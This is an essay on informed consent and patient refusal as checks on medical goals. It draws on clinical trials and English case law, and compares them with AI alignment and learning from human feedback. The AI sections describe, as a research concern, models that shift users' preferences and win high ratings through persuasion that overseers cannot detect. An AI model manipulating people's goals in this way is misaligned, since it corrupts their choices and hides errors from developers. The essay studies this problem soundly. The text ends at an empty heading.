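# Patient refusal and informed consent as checks on persuasive AI

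## How do patients correct what medicine is aiming at?

Informed consent is permission for treatment from a person who has capacity, has the relevant information and chooses voluntarily. An informed refusal is a decision to decline treatment, made under the same three conditions. Capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information needed for a particular decision, and to communicate a choice. Courts and ethicists have developed detailed tests from these ideas, mainly to protect people's say over what happens to their bodies. Doctors can also learn from a patient's answer. A refusal shows that something in the plan was wrong, or at least that the patient thinks so.

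Corrective feedback is anything patients say or do that shows their carers a mistake about facts, means or goals. Doctors need it partly because they aim for health without an agreed definition of it. People now also ask AI systems about their health, and these systems may be able to change what a person believes or wants. If they can, patients' feedback may no longer correct the systems' mistakes.

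### A patient on blood-pressure tablets

A hypothetical 78-year-old woman takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure. At a check-up she tells her doctor that she gets dizzy when she stands up from weeding. A few weeks later she stops taking the tablets. When the doctor asks why, she says she would rather garden safely than gain a few months of life.

The woman is invented, but her complaints are ordinary. Davenport, Ouellet and Tinetti (2021), in *Use of the Patient-Identified Top Health Priority in Care Decision-making*, report what 129 older patients in Connecticut most wanted to work on. Nine named dizziness or poor balance. One asked for a medication check so as to be "less dizzy when doing yard work", and another wanted to taper off metoprolol, a blood-pressure drug, to be able to walk briskly uphill. The estimate of "a few months" is also about right. *Systolic Hypertension in the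 Elderly*, a large trial of a blood-pressure drug, followed its participants for 22 years, and *Legacy in Cardiovascular Risk Factors Control* puts the gain at one day of life for each month of treatment. At that rate, ten years of tablets would add about four months.

Her remark about dizziness corrects the doctor on a matter of fact. The doctor believed that the dose suited her, and blood pressure readings taken while she was sitting gave no reason to doubt it. She may be wrong about the cause. Davenport and colleagues suggest that clinicians tell patients the trouble could lie elsewhere and try one change at a time. The doctor can also investigate a report like this without relying on her word, for instance by measuring her blood pressure again when she stands up.

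Stopping the tablets instead corrects the choice of means, or the trade-off between a treatment's benefits and its burdens. Her dizziness did not force her to stop, since another patient with the same symptom might well carry on. A refusal without an explanation also leaves the doctor guessing why. One of the Connecticut patients had three reasons for wanting to stop taking a blood thinner: worry about bleeding, the cost, and a wish to shave again. Davenport and colleagues therefore advise clinicians to ask what the patient finds burdensome. If nobody asks, a doctor who finds her blood pressure up again, and does not know that she has stopped, may conclude that the drug is too weak and prescribe more.

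She corrects the goal with her sentence about the garden. The doctor had been treating her to postpone stroke and death, but for her, success now means being able to kneel among her plants and get up again without falling. Her priorities are not unusual. Tinetti, Costello and colleagues (2021), in *Outcome Goals and Health Care Preferences of Older Adults*, collected 459 goals from 163 patients, nearly all of them white, at the same Connecticut practice. Twelve of the goals were about gardening, and almost a quarter were about activities with family and friends. Only four people named a goal that concerned managing their health or living longer, and all four tied it to an event that mattered to them, such as the birth of a grandchild.

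That last figure needs some care. The staff who ran the interviews told patients that goals should be activities they wanted to be able to do, and prompted them until the goals were specific and realistic. Someone who simply wanted to live as long as possible would have had trouble saying so in that format. Still, *Guiding Post-Hospital Recovery by ‘What Matters’* describes a similar leaning among older adults with three or more chronic disorders, most of whom prefer treatments that relieve symptoms to treatments that may extend life. Doctors do not always find this out. According to *How older patients prioritise their multiple health problems*, physicians tend to look at clinical aspects while patients think about everyday life, and the physicians' view too often decides what gets treated. (Whether care improves when doctors do listen is an empirical matter, with its own body of trials.)

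A patient who puts her garden ahead of a longer life may have changed her mind, or she may always have cared most about the garden while the doctor assumed otherwise. Tinetti and colleagues began their interviews with values, meaning who and what matters most to a person, because values tend to stay stable while goals shift with life and health. *Precision medicine for older adults with multimorbidity* makes the same distinction between enduring beliefs and the more specific outcomes people pursue because of them. The doctor has to change the plan whether the patient's goal changed or was misunderstood. If it changed, one can also ask what changed it and whether the doctor contributed.

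### Treating people without a definition of health

Philosophers have argued for half a century about what the doctor in this example was aiming at. *Justificatory explanations in machine learning* summarises Christopher Boorse's theory, in which a disease is an internal state that depresses a bodily function below the level typical of humans of the same age and sex. Health is the absence of disease, and identifying diseases is a job for natural science. The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt includes the person's own aims in the definition. *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* quotes his definition: a person is completely healthy who has "the ability, given standard circumstances, to reach all his or her vital goals", where vital goals are those the person needs for minimal happiness. For Boorse, the gardener's health depends on how her heart, arteries and sense of balance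 work compared with those of other women her age, whereas for Nordenfelt it matters whether she can garden. Both accounts have difficult cases. Boorse's critics point to common conditions that are plainly diseases, such as tooth decay, the stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*. High blood pressure in old age looks similar: 127 of the 163 Connecticut patients had it, though the study recruited people with several illnesses. *Health, Illness and Disease* explains that Nordenfelt's vital goals are not simply whatever a person says she wants, because babies and people with dementia have them too. The gardener's remark is therefore evidence about her vital goals, but she could be mistaken.

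Doctors can treat patients without an agreed definition of health. *What in the world is global health?* finds that value-free, value-laden and hybrid accounts of health still coexist, along with a sceptical view that no unified account is possible. The World Health Organization's definition, "complete physical, mental and social well-being", would not help anyone choose a dose. The philosopher Hesslow argued in 1993, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that most clinical decisions do not need a concept of disease, because they depend on how to improve the patient's condition. This seems right for the gardener. She and her doctor can agree that a stroke and a fall would both be bad, and discuss a lower dose, without deciding whether her blood pressure counts as a disease. Definitions matter more when one rule has to apply to everyone, as in health insurance.

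### The comparison with AI

The phrase "human values" is similarly vague in research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people intend and value. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in. The essay *the ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug* defends the phrase as a deliberate placeholder, arguing in part that newcomers otherwise rush to debate which values to choose when nobody yet knows how to aim a system reliably at anything. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) treats the lack of definition as more serious and identifies difficulties that the gardener's doctor also faced with a single patient: someone has to decide what the target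 should be, someone has to find out what people in fact want and what actions will lead to, and the target may change in the meantime.

Developers already use people's reactions when building these systems. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and can then answer questions in ordinary language. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn more of a numerical reward. To train a model on human ratings, developers have people score or compare its answers, then use the results to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. *Positive AI* (2023) counts this kind of training among the successes of technical alignment work.

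Ratings give limited feedback, though. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) gives the example of a request for health advice. A rater comparing two replies has to weigh accuracy against both referring the user to an expert and calming the user down, but the rating shows only which reply the rater chose, not why. The gardener's decision to stop her tablets likewise didn't show her reasons until someone asked her about it.

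Doctors help people without a finished theory of health, partly because patients report problems, refuse what is offered and change their minds. An AI system told to serve human values also lacks a finished theory of its target, but its users can do the same, so perhaps it can help them without one. This argument by analogy is not an established position in either field. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) come close to it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They compare eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change, and find that each one either tends to cause undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. They remain cautiously optimistic because people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a unifying theory of how to help someone who changes. Their comparison is with human helpfulness in general,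 so applying it to medicine and refusal is a further step.

The history of psychiatry gives the argument some support. Until the 1970s, psychiatrists generally regarded homosexuality as a mental illness. Activists objected that the diagnosis rested on moral disapproval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their lobbying, rather than any new discovery, changed the classification. Defenders of a value-free concept of disease reply that the activists only held psychiatrists to their own scientific standards. On both accounts, objections from outside the profession's consensus corrected what medicine was aiming at. This was possible only because psychiatrists had not persuaded everyone that the diagnosis was right.

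### When feedback can correct an adviser

Feedback corrects an adviser only to the extent that the adviser does not determine it. The psychiatric case points to this condition, and the whole analogy depends on it. Suppose the gardener's doctor kindly tells her at every visit that everyone gets a little dizzy at her age, and after a while she stops mentioning it. Her medical notes now look the same as those of a patient who tolerates the drug well, but her silence is better evidence of how the doctor talks to her than of how the tablets affect her. The doctor can influence her goal in the same way. If the doctor talks her out of caring about the garden, the treatment will then fit her goals perfectly.

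Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a mathematical version of this condition. They study a system that is still learning what it should be rewarded for while it already tries to earn the reward. Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever answer comes back. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, worth 10 points against 1. If the parents agree with each other, asking either of them reveals something that was true beforehand, and the child learns. If the mother is sure to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask, and nothing deserves the name of learning. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" when it has this form:

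P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over every possible world μ

Here R is a candidate goal and h is the record of everything the learner has done and heard. Under the formula, the record can change the learner's estimate of the goal only through what it reveals about the world, so the learner's own actions cannot determine what the goal is.

They also define a weaker property, "unriggable", which requires only that the learner's actions make no difference to the learned goal on average. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child then has no reason to prefer asking one parent, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career. A patient could be in this position if her answer depended on which of two equally fair doctors happened to ask her, even though nobody had steered her.

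No clinic could meet the strict condition, and none should try, because informed consent requires the doctor to give the patient information that can change her answer. In the blood-pressure trial, the drug also lowered the rate of strokes, heart attacks and heart failure, and a stroke could end the gardening as surely as a fall could. A doctor who explains this may change the patient's mind, and her answer afterwards is a better guide to what she wants. The formalism of Armstrong and colleagues also assumes that the right goal already exists for the learner to discover, whereas some patients work out what they want during the conversation.

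Even programmes designed to put patients' priorities first influence patients a good deal. Davenport and colleagues offer clinicians a script for a patient who no longer wants to see her lung specialist. The doctor acknowledges her reluctance, then says the visits may be necessary if she is to breathe well enough to go out with her husband and see her children. This persuasion gives her a reason she can assess, but it also uses her own stated goal to move her towards care she dislikes. In the study by Tinetti and colleagues, the interviewers' prompts helped shape the goals themselves. If influence of any kind invalidated patients' feedback, patients could not have corrected medicine even before chatbots existed.

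The condition is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how much of the patient's answer an adviser can produce at will. Which kinds of influence still leave a choice the patient's own is a separate legal and ethical question. The interviews in Connecticut took 20 to 30 minutes, and the patients then went home to people who might well disagree with the interviewer. An AI system may be available at any hour, for as long as the patient wants to talk.

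Scale can also make an AI's persuasion harder to detect. If one of the ten clinicians in the Connecticut study had habitually talked patients out of their complaints, the other nine clinicians' patients would still have complained, and somebody might have noticed the difference. A single language model can advise many doctors' patients with the same slant, so there may be no such difference to notice.

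Doctors and AI models also face different incentives. A doctor may enjoy being agreed with, but her habits do not update automatically every time a patient leaves satisfied. Training on human ratings directly adjusts a model towards whatever people approve of, and Carroll and colleagues show that common training objectives can reward a system for changing people's preferences in ways they may not truly want. If such a system persuaded the gardener that she never much cared for the garden, she might rate its advice highly, and its developers could not tell from the rating that anything had gone wrong.

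## What is the evidence that listening to patients improves care?

The evidence is strongest where patients correct their doctors about facts, because researchers can randomly assign patients to a system for reporting symptoms. When patients refuse an operation or change what they want from treatment, the evidence comes mostly from surveys, trials of information materials and the history of surgery, since researchers cannot assign anyone to do either.

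### Reporting symptoms during cancer treatment

Cancer doctors miss many symptoms. Clinicians recorded fewer symptoms than their patients did, and rated them as milder, in the comparisons cited in *Longitudinal Patterns of Symptoms in Patients Undergoing Chemotherapy*. *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring* (Basch, Deal and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of online symptom reporting with 766 people starting chemotherapy for metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread) at a specialist hospital in New York. One group used a website to report 12 common symptoms at and between appointments. The website emailed the patient's nurse if a symptom was severe or had worsened, and the oncologist received a summary at each visit. The other group had usual care, in which patients could mention symptoms at appointments or phone the office.

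The trial's main outcome was quality of life after six months. According to *Remote Oncology Care*, it improved for 34% of the patients who used the website and 18% of those under usual care, and fewer website users went to an emergency department (34% against 41%). Basch and colleagues later found that median survival was 31.2 months in the website group and 26.0 months under usual care. Patients in the website group died at a 17% lower rate (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

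A questionnaire might lengthen patients' lives in two ways. Nurses acted on 77% of the alerts, for example by giving advice by telephone, arranging medication or changing the chemotherapy dose, and this may have stopped small problems from becoming dangerous. Patients who reported symptoms also stayed on chemotherapy longer, for an average of 8.2 months compared with 6.3. But the trial took place at a single hospital, and the researchers decided on the survival analysis after they had designed the trial, though before they analysed the data.

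Basch then led a larger trial, PRO-TECT, which enrolled 1,191 people with metastatic cancer at 52 community practices and had survival as its main outcome from the start. MDedge's *Remote symptom monitoring in advanced cancer improves quality of life* explains that the researchers randomised whole practices, and patients at half of them answered weekly questions for up to a year, online or through an automated telephone line. In the final results, reported in UNC Lineberger's *Electronic reporting of symptoms by cancer patients can improve quality of life*, the two groups lived about equally long. The hazard ratio was 0.99, with an interval of 0.83 to 1.17, according to Healio's *Electronic symptom reporting reduces ED visits, improves quality of life* (2025).

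Patients still benefited in other ways. Their physical function held up for a median of 12.6 months before deteriorating, compared with 8.5 months under usual care, and they averaged 1.02 emergency visits in the first year, compared with 1.3. The average gain in physical function was modest, at about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale after three months, according to ESMO's *Electronic symptom monitoring with PROs improves patient reported physical function*.

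Basch has pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic as a possible reason the survival benefit disappeared, since it delayed treatment and drew staff away during part of PRO-TECT. About a quarter of the nurses were also reluctant to keep using the system because of the extra work, particularly the alerts that prompted them to phone patients. Community practices may also have had less capacity to respond than a large specialist hospital. These explanations are reasonable but untested, and the difference between the trials may be largely due to chance. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that, if the true effect was the same in both trials, a gap this wide would occur by chance about one time in six. Averaging the two results gives a hazard ratio of about 0.91, with an interval that just includes no effect. *The Effects of Patient-Reported Outcome Screening*, a meta-analysis completed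 before PRO-TECT's survival results came out, had already found insufficient evidence that patients lived longer.

Two German trials published in 2026 bear on how much the benefit of listening to patients depends on how clinics respond. In *Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, Karsten, Gebert and colleagues (2026) analysed 909 women, half of whom filled in weekly questionnaires that could prompt a call from the clinic. After six months, these women's fatigue scores were 5.4 points lower than the control group's, more than the 3.3 points the researchers regarded as noticeable to patients. The alerts may not explain all of the difference, because the women first rated their fatigue after randomisation and the control group was already more tired. Survival also looked better with alerts, but the clinics lost track of more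 women in the control group, and Karsten and colleagues treat the survival finding as exploratory.

In *Real-Time Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Digital Triage and Care-Team Integration*, Deutsch, Volmer and colleagues (2026) gave an app to two groups of patients with early breast cancer. Only one group had weekly screening that could alert the care team. That group did better on fatigue, anxiety and social participation, but every difference was smaller than the five points the researchers considered the minimum meaningful difference. So the alerts seem to add a small benefit beyond that of an app and occasional questionnaires. Symptom reporting makes treatment more bearable when staff act on the reports, but it is uncertain whether it prolongs life.

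### What patients want and what doctors think they want

Doctors can also misjudge which treatment a patient would choose. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn argued in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012) that a doctor needs an accurate "preference diagnosis" as well as a medical one, because each option has its own risks and benefits. They call such mistakes silent because, as they explain in *Patients’ preferences matter*, doctors rarely discover them. A patient who has the wrong operation for her priorities may recover well and never come back to complain.

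Fierce Healthcare's *Doctors often misdiagnose patient treatment preferences* repeats two of their examples. In one study, doctors believed that keeping the breast was the top priority for 71% of patients with breast cancer, but only 7% of the patients said it was. In another, 40% fewer men with benign prostate disease preferred surgery once they knew that it could affect their sex lives. Asking these men for their preference any earlier would have produced a misleading answer, because they needed that information to know what they wanted.

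Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options, give the likely benefits and harms, and help people work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review, pools 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point test of knowledge and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, although the reviewers have only moderate confidence in that estimate. Using an aid during a consultation added about a minute and a half.

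In the 2017 edition of the Cochrane review, people who used a decision aid were about 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, a result on the border of statistical significance, and about 12% less likely to have a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. But people with diabetes who used an aid were more likely to start a new medicine, so better information does not always put people off treatment.

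It is harder to show that these choices were better. Regret was about the same with or without an aid, which is a little surprising if far more people were getting what they wanted. Comparing people's choices with their values is also an imperfect test, because aids encourage people to think about their values and may change both. The gain in knowledge doesn't have this problem.

### Operating without blood

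Sometimes many patients refuse the same treatment, and doctors have to find an alternative. Jehovah's Witnesses have refused blood transfusions since the 1940s because they believe the Bible forbids them. Many surgeons would not perform major operations without the option of a transfusion, but Denton Cooley, a heart surgeon in Houston, was willing to. Surgeons then commonly filled the heart-lung machine with donated blood before an operation, but Cooley's team used a sugar solution instead. In *Cardiovascular Surgery in Jehovah's Witnesses*, Ott and Cooley (1977) described 542 operations performed without transfusions. About 9% of the patients died within 30 days, but the surgeons considered blood loss the main cause of only three deaths.

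The refusals also produced evidence that no ethics committee would have let researchers collect deliberately. Carson, Noveck and colleagues (2002) studied 300 surgical patients who declined transfusion on religious grounds and whose haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, fell to 8 grams per decilitre or lower (healthy adults have at least about 12). Nobody with a level between 7.1 and 8 died within 30 days. Many doctors had been transfusing patients whenever haemoglobin dropped below 10, so this result suggested that they were giving blood too readily. But about a third of patients with levels between 4.1 and 5 died within 30 days, which showed how dangerous it can be to refuse transfusion under all circumstances.

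None of this established that other patients would be safe with less blood, because surgeons chose which Witnesses to operate on and prepared them with unusual care. Randomised trials were needed. In the best known, Hébert, Wells and colleagues (1999) assigned 838 intensive care patients to receive blood when their haemoglobin fell below either 7 or 10 g/dL. Deaths within 30 days were 18.7% with the lower threshold and 23.3% with the higher one. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that waiting did harm. Mazer, Whitlock and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion in about 5,000 heart operations, where a lower threshold reduced the share of patients receiving blood from 73% to 52%.

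The Witnesses' refusals gave surgeons a reason to develop blood-saving methods, and operations on Witnesses showed that major surgery was possible with these methods. The trials showed when it was safe to hold back blood from patients who would accept it. They did not test refusing blood altogether, since every patient could have a transfusion if their hemoglobin fell far enough. Other pressures mattered too, above all the discovery in the 1980s that donated blood could carry HIV. The refusals helped medicine even though the Witnesses had not set out to correct medical opinion and most of their surgeons presumably did not share the belief behind them.

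### The one-step mastectomy

Until the 1970s, an American woman with a lump in her breast usually signed one consent form for both a biopsy and a mastectomy. The surgeon removed a sample while she was under general anaesthetic, and a pathologist examined it at once. If it was cancerous, the surgeon removed the breast in the same operation, so the woman did not know beforehand whether she would lose it. The standard operation, the radical mastectomy, also removed the chest muscles and the lymph nodes in the armpit.

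Barron Lerner's history *The Breast Cancer Wars* (2001) describes women who refused to consent in advance to a mastectomy if their biopsy showed cancer. The writer Babette Rosmond refused to sign the consent form in 1971 and found a surgeon who would remove only part of the breast. The journalist Rose Kushner insisted in 1974 on having the biopsy alone. When it showed cancer, she accepted a less extensive mastectomy, but had trouble finding a surgeon to perform it. Kushner then campaigned for other women to have the same choice. In 1979 she sat on an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health that recommended separating the biopsy from the treatment in most cases and no longer treated the radical mastectomy as the standard operation.

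Whether smaller operations were safe was a separate question. The surgeon Bernard Fisher had been testing them in trials since 1971, before Kushner fell ill. He thought breast cancer often spreads through the blood before anyone finds it, in which case cutting more widely would not help. Fisher, Anderson and colleagues (2002) followed 1,851 women for 20 years after a mastectomy, removal of the lump alone, or removal of the lump followed by radiotherapy. Survival was about the same in all three groups, at 46% or 47%. In Milan, Veronesi, Cascinelli and colleagues (2002) also found no difference in survival between radical mastectomy and breast-conserving surgery with radiotherapy.

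Fisher's trial also showed a risk in refusing everything beyond the smallest operation. Cancer came back in the same breast in 39% of women who had only the lump removed, against 14% of those who also had radiotherapy. Refusal alone could not have revealed this. Women such as Rosmond and Kushner helped end the one-step procedure and made surgeons more willing to discuss alternatives, but they were not the reason the trials began. The separate biopsy hardly needed a trial, because it gave women the time to decide they had been asking for.

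Patients can also campaign for a treatment that does not work. In the 1990s many American women with advanced breast cancer demanded very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own blood-forming cells, and some sued insurers that refused to pay. A randomised trial by Stadtmauer, O'Neill and colleagues (2000) then found that the treatment did not lengthen survival compared with ordinary chemotherapy. The women knew they wanted more time but were mistaken about which treatment would provide it. Campaigners also do not speak for every patient. The doctors who thought that 71% of women put keeping the breast first may have generalised too far from the campaigns of the 1970s.

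### When patients revise what they want

Illness can change what a person regards as a good life. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) call this response shift and divide it into changes in a person's internal standards, in their values, and in what they take quality of life to mean. For example, a man who used to need a long run to call a day good may, after a year of heart failure, call a day good if he can walk to the shops, which is a change in his standards. If he now cares more about his grandchildren than about exercise, his values have changed too.

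Healthy people tend not to foresee that patients can adapt to serious illness. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied 49 healthy people and 49 people on dialysis, who spend hours each week attached to a machine that cleans their blood. Participants reported their moods repeatedly over a week when prompted by a handheld computer. The two groups reported similar moods, although the healthy participants had expected dialysis patients to be far less happy. Someone who refuses dialysis in advance because they expect life on it to be unbearable may therefore be predicting poorly. The study left out people who had refused dialysis or died, so it cannot show that everyone adapts.

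*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked the same people more than once about treatment near the end of life, and found that most kept their original preference. Decisions to forgo treatment were generally more stable than decisions to have it. But a sizeable minority changed their minds, sometimes in a consistent direction. Fried, Byers and colleagues (2006) interviewed 226 older people with advanced illness for up to two years. Over time, they became more willing to accept treatment that would leave them disabled, especially if their own abilities had declined. A written refusal from several years ago is good evidence of what a patient wants, but it's worth asking again while the patient can still answer.

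The most direct evidence that care improves when doctors follow these revised goals comes from the Connecticut practice where staff asked older patients about gardening and grandchildren. Tinetti, Naik and colleagues (2019) compared 163 patients whose clinicians worked from their stated priorities with 203 who had usual care. Clinicians stopped at least one medicine for 52% of the first group and 34% of the second, and the first group found their treatment less of a burden. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed from the start, and stopping medicines probably explains part of the lower burden. This evidence is encouraging but much weaker than that from the symptom trials.

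### Feedback that is mistaken or missing

Some refusals rest on false beliefs and do great harm. Johnson, Park and colleagues (2018) identified 281 Americans with curable cancers who had chosen alternative medicine instead of any standard treatment. They died at two and a half times the rate of similar patients who had standard treatment. The records did not include their reasons for refusing. Some may have understood the odds and accepted them, but many probably expected the alternative to work. A doctor can respect such a refusal, but it is not evidence about whether chemotherapy works.

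Agreement can be just as uninformed. Cassileth, Zupkis and colleagues (1980) questioned 200 cancer patients within a day of their signing consent forms. Only 60% understood the purpose and nature of the treatment, and 55% could name even one major risk. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012) studied patients having chemotherapy for lung or bowel cancer that had already spread. Chemotherapy can extend life in these cases, but 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with bowel cancer did not appear to understand that it was very unlikely to cure them. Their doctors could easily have taken consent as a sign that the patients thought a few more months were worth the side effects, when many were hoping for a cure.

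Other patients know what is wrong but don't say so. Basch told Healio that people may feel reluctant to raise a symptom, or may assume it is normal for someone in their situation. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 4,500 Americans in two online samples and found that between 61% and 81% had withheld something relevant from a clinician. In both samples, people most often withheld that they disagreed with the clinician's recommendation. Many said they withheld information because they did not want to be lectured.

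A weekly questionnaire reaches some of these people, because every patient gets the same questions and answers them without a doctor watching. Patients in PRO-TECT completed more than 90% of their questionnaires. About a third chose the automated telephone line over the website, and MDedge reports that these were largely rural patients with lower incomes and more difficulty understanding health information.

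## When is a consent or refusal the patient's own?

A patient who speaks up may still be repeating what somebody else wants. English judges have had to decide when this has happened. In the best-known case, the patient was unconscious, and the judges had to decide whether she had had capacity, known enough and acted voluntarily when she made her choice.

### A refusal under a mother's influence

In July 1992 a woman of about 20, known in court as Miss T, was in hospital with pneumonia after a road accident. She was 34 weeks pregnant, in severe pain and taking pethidine, a strong painkiller. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness. Miss T had never joined the faith, and had recently told her father that she did not belong to it. After some time alone with her mother, she told a nurse, unprompted, that she did not want a blood transfusion. She repeated this that night, just after travelling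 alone with her mother in an ambulance. She asked whether doctors could use something else, such as a sugar solution. A doctor said they could, though it would carry oxygen less well. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her.

The patient's baby was stillborn, and her condition worsened until she was on a ventilator and could no longer answer. Her father and boyfriend went to court. The first judge thought the refusal was her own but that she had not meant it to cover an emergency in which she might die. In *Re T* (1992), the Court of Appeal agreed that doctors could lawfully give her blood. Lord Donaldson, the senior judge, saw ample evidence that she had been too ill to decide and that her mother's influence had in any case invalidated the refusal. Lady Justice Butler-Sloss did not disturb the first judge's finding on capacity and relied on the mother's influence.

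Lord Donaldson accepted even strong persuasion so long as the patient still decided for herself. He said doctors should ask whether she means what she says or is "merely saying it for a quiet life", to satisfy someone else, or because she can no longer think for herself. They should consider how tired, ill or depressed she is, and how close she is to the persuader. Lord Justice Staughton pointed out that every decision results from some influence, including a surgeon's advice. He said influence invalidates a decision when it leads a patient "to depart from her own wishes" to an extent that the law regards as undue. He admitted he could suggest nothing more precise.

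The judges presumed that every adult has the capacity to decide, but pain, shock or drugs can remove it temporarily, and more serious decisions require more of it. The law in 1992 required a patient to know only in broad terms what the procedure was and what it would do. A doctor who didn't mention a risk might be liable for negligence, but the patient's consent was still valid. Misinforming the patient, however, could invalidate her consent or refusal.

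Doctors now have to tell patients much more. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned a woman with diabetes who had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician told her nothing false but did not mention this risk, because she believed that most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen caused catastrophic injuries. The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Doctors cannot decide whether a risk is material from percentages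 alone, and getting a signature on a form does not fulfil their duty. The judges expected them to discuss the decision in terms the patient can follow, without pressure to accept their recommendation.

### A refusal that doctors could not bring themselves to obey

Ms B was in her early forties and in charge of staff training at a hospital when a bleed in her spinal cord paralysed her from the neck down in February 2001. She could not breathe without a ventilator, and in April she formally asked the hospital treating her to remove it. Two psychiatrists found that she had capacity and then changed their reports. In August another psychiatrist found her competent, and the hospital accepted this, but the staff still would not switch the ventilator off. Her doctors could not bring themselves to do it, though they did not suspect that anyone had influenced her. The staff offered to reduce the ventilator's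 support over about three weeks. She refused because she expected that this would make her die slowly and in pain.

In *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), Butler-Sloss, by then president of the High Court's Family Division, heard evidence from Ms B in the intensive care unit. She ruled that Ms B had been competent since August and that the hospital had treated her unlawfully from then on. She awarded Ms B £100 in damages, according to The Independent's *Miss B*. Ms B moved to another hospital, where doctors withdrew the ventilator, and she died the following month.

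A spinal surgeon told the court that Ms B could not make a fully informed decision until she had tried rehabilitation and life outside hospital, which might take two years. Butler-Sloss thought this was excellent advice for most patients but rejected it as a legal requirement, because nobody could then refuse rehabilitation without first going through it, and patients often have to choose treatments they have never experienced. She was more impressed by a psychiatrist, Dr Sensky, who thought the doctors had started from a decision they disliked and had looked too little at whether Ms B was competent to make it. In her guidance for later cases, Butler-Sloss warned doctors that a refusal they find baffling may reflect different values rather than a lack of competence.

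Parliament has since put much the same principle into statute. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise. The word "merely" leaves room for an unwise decision to count alongside other evidence, much as Lord Donaldson had allowed a surprising choice to tip the balance where there were other grounds for doubting a patient's capacity. If the 78-year-old gardener stops her blood-pressure tablets, her doctor cannot infer from that alone that she is unable to decide, but should look into her capacity if she has also forgotten what the tablets are for.

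In practice, doctors check a patient's capacity to decide when she disagrees with them. Psychiatrists repeatedly assessed Ms B while she was asking to die. Yet when she agreed to try rehabilitation, the staff began making long-term plans, even though the hospital considered her incapable of deciding at the time. Checking refusals more carefully is understandable, since a mistaken refusal can kill. But if an adviser talks a patient into agreeing with her doctor, the hospital is unlikely to inquire.

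### Pressure from the clinic itself

Pattinson (2002), in *Undue Influence in the Context of Medical Treatment*, compares Miss T's case, in which the pressure came from her mother, with one in which it came from a fertility clinic. Mr U had signed a form allowing his wife to use his stored sperm if he died. This was against the clinic's policy, and two days before Mrs U was due to start treatment, a nurse asked him to change the form. Mrs U said the nurse had strongly implied that treatment would stop if he didn't. The nurse said treatment would only have been delayed until the couple had had counselling. Mr U changed the form and died unexpectedly soon afterwards.

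Butler-Sloss heard this case too. She thought the pressure must have been considerable but had not overcome the will of an educated man of 47 in good health. In *Mrs U v Centre for Reproductive Medicine* (2002), the Court of Appeal upheld her decision, which allowed the clinic to destroy the sperm. Pattinson objects that education is little protection for someone who desperately wants a child and depends on the clinic to have one. Mr U also had no reason to expect an early death, so it must have seemed to him that he would lose almost nothing by giving way.

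Pattinson proposes that courts presume undue influence whenever a medical adviser presses a patient towards a particular decision, unless the patient needed persuading only because she had misunderstood the science. The adviser would then have to prove that the patient decided freely, for instance by showing that she had received independent advice. English courts already make a similar presumption when a patient gives a doctor a suspiciously large gift. In a case under the legislation on stored sperm, however, the Court of Appeal held that a clinic should be able to rely on a signed form until someone clearly establishes that it is invalid.

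The burden of proof would matter a great deal if the adviser were an AI system, because a patient could hardly reconstruct how months of conversation had influenced her. But a chatbot can keep a transcript, which would give a court better evidence than the court had in Miss T's case, where her mother never disclosed what she had said at the bedside.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

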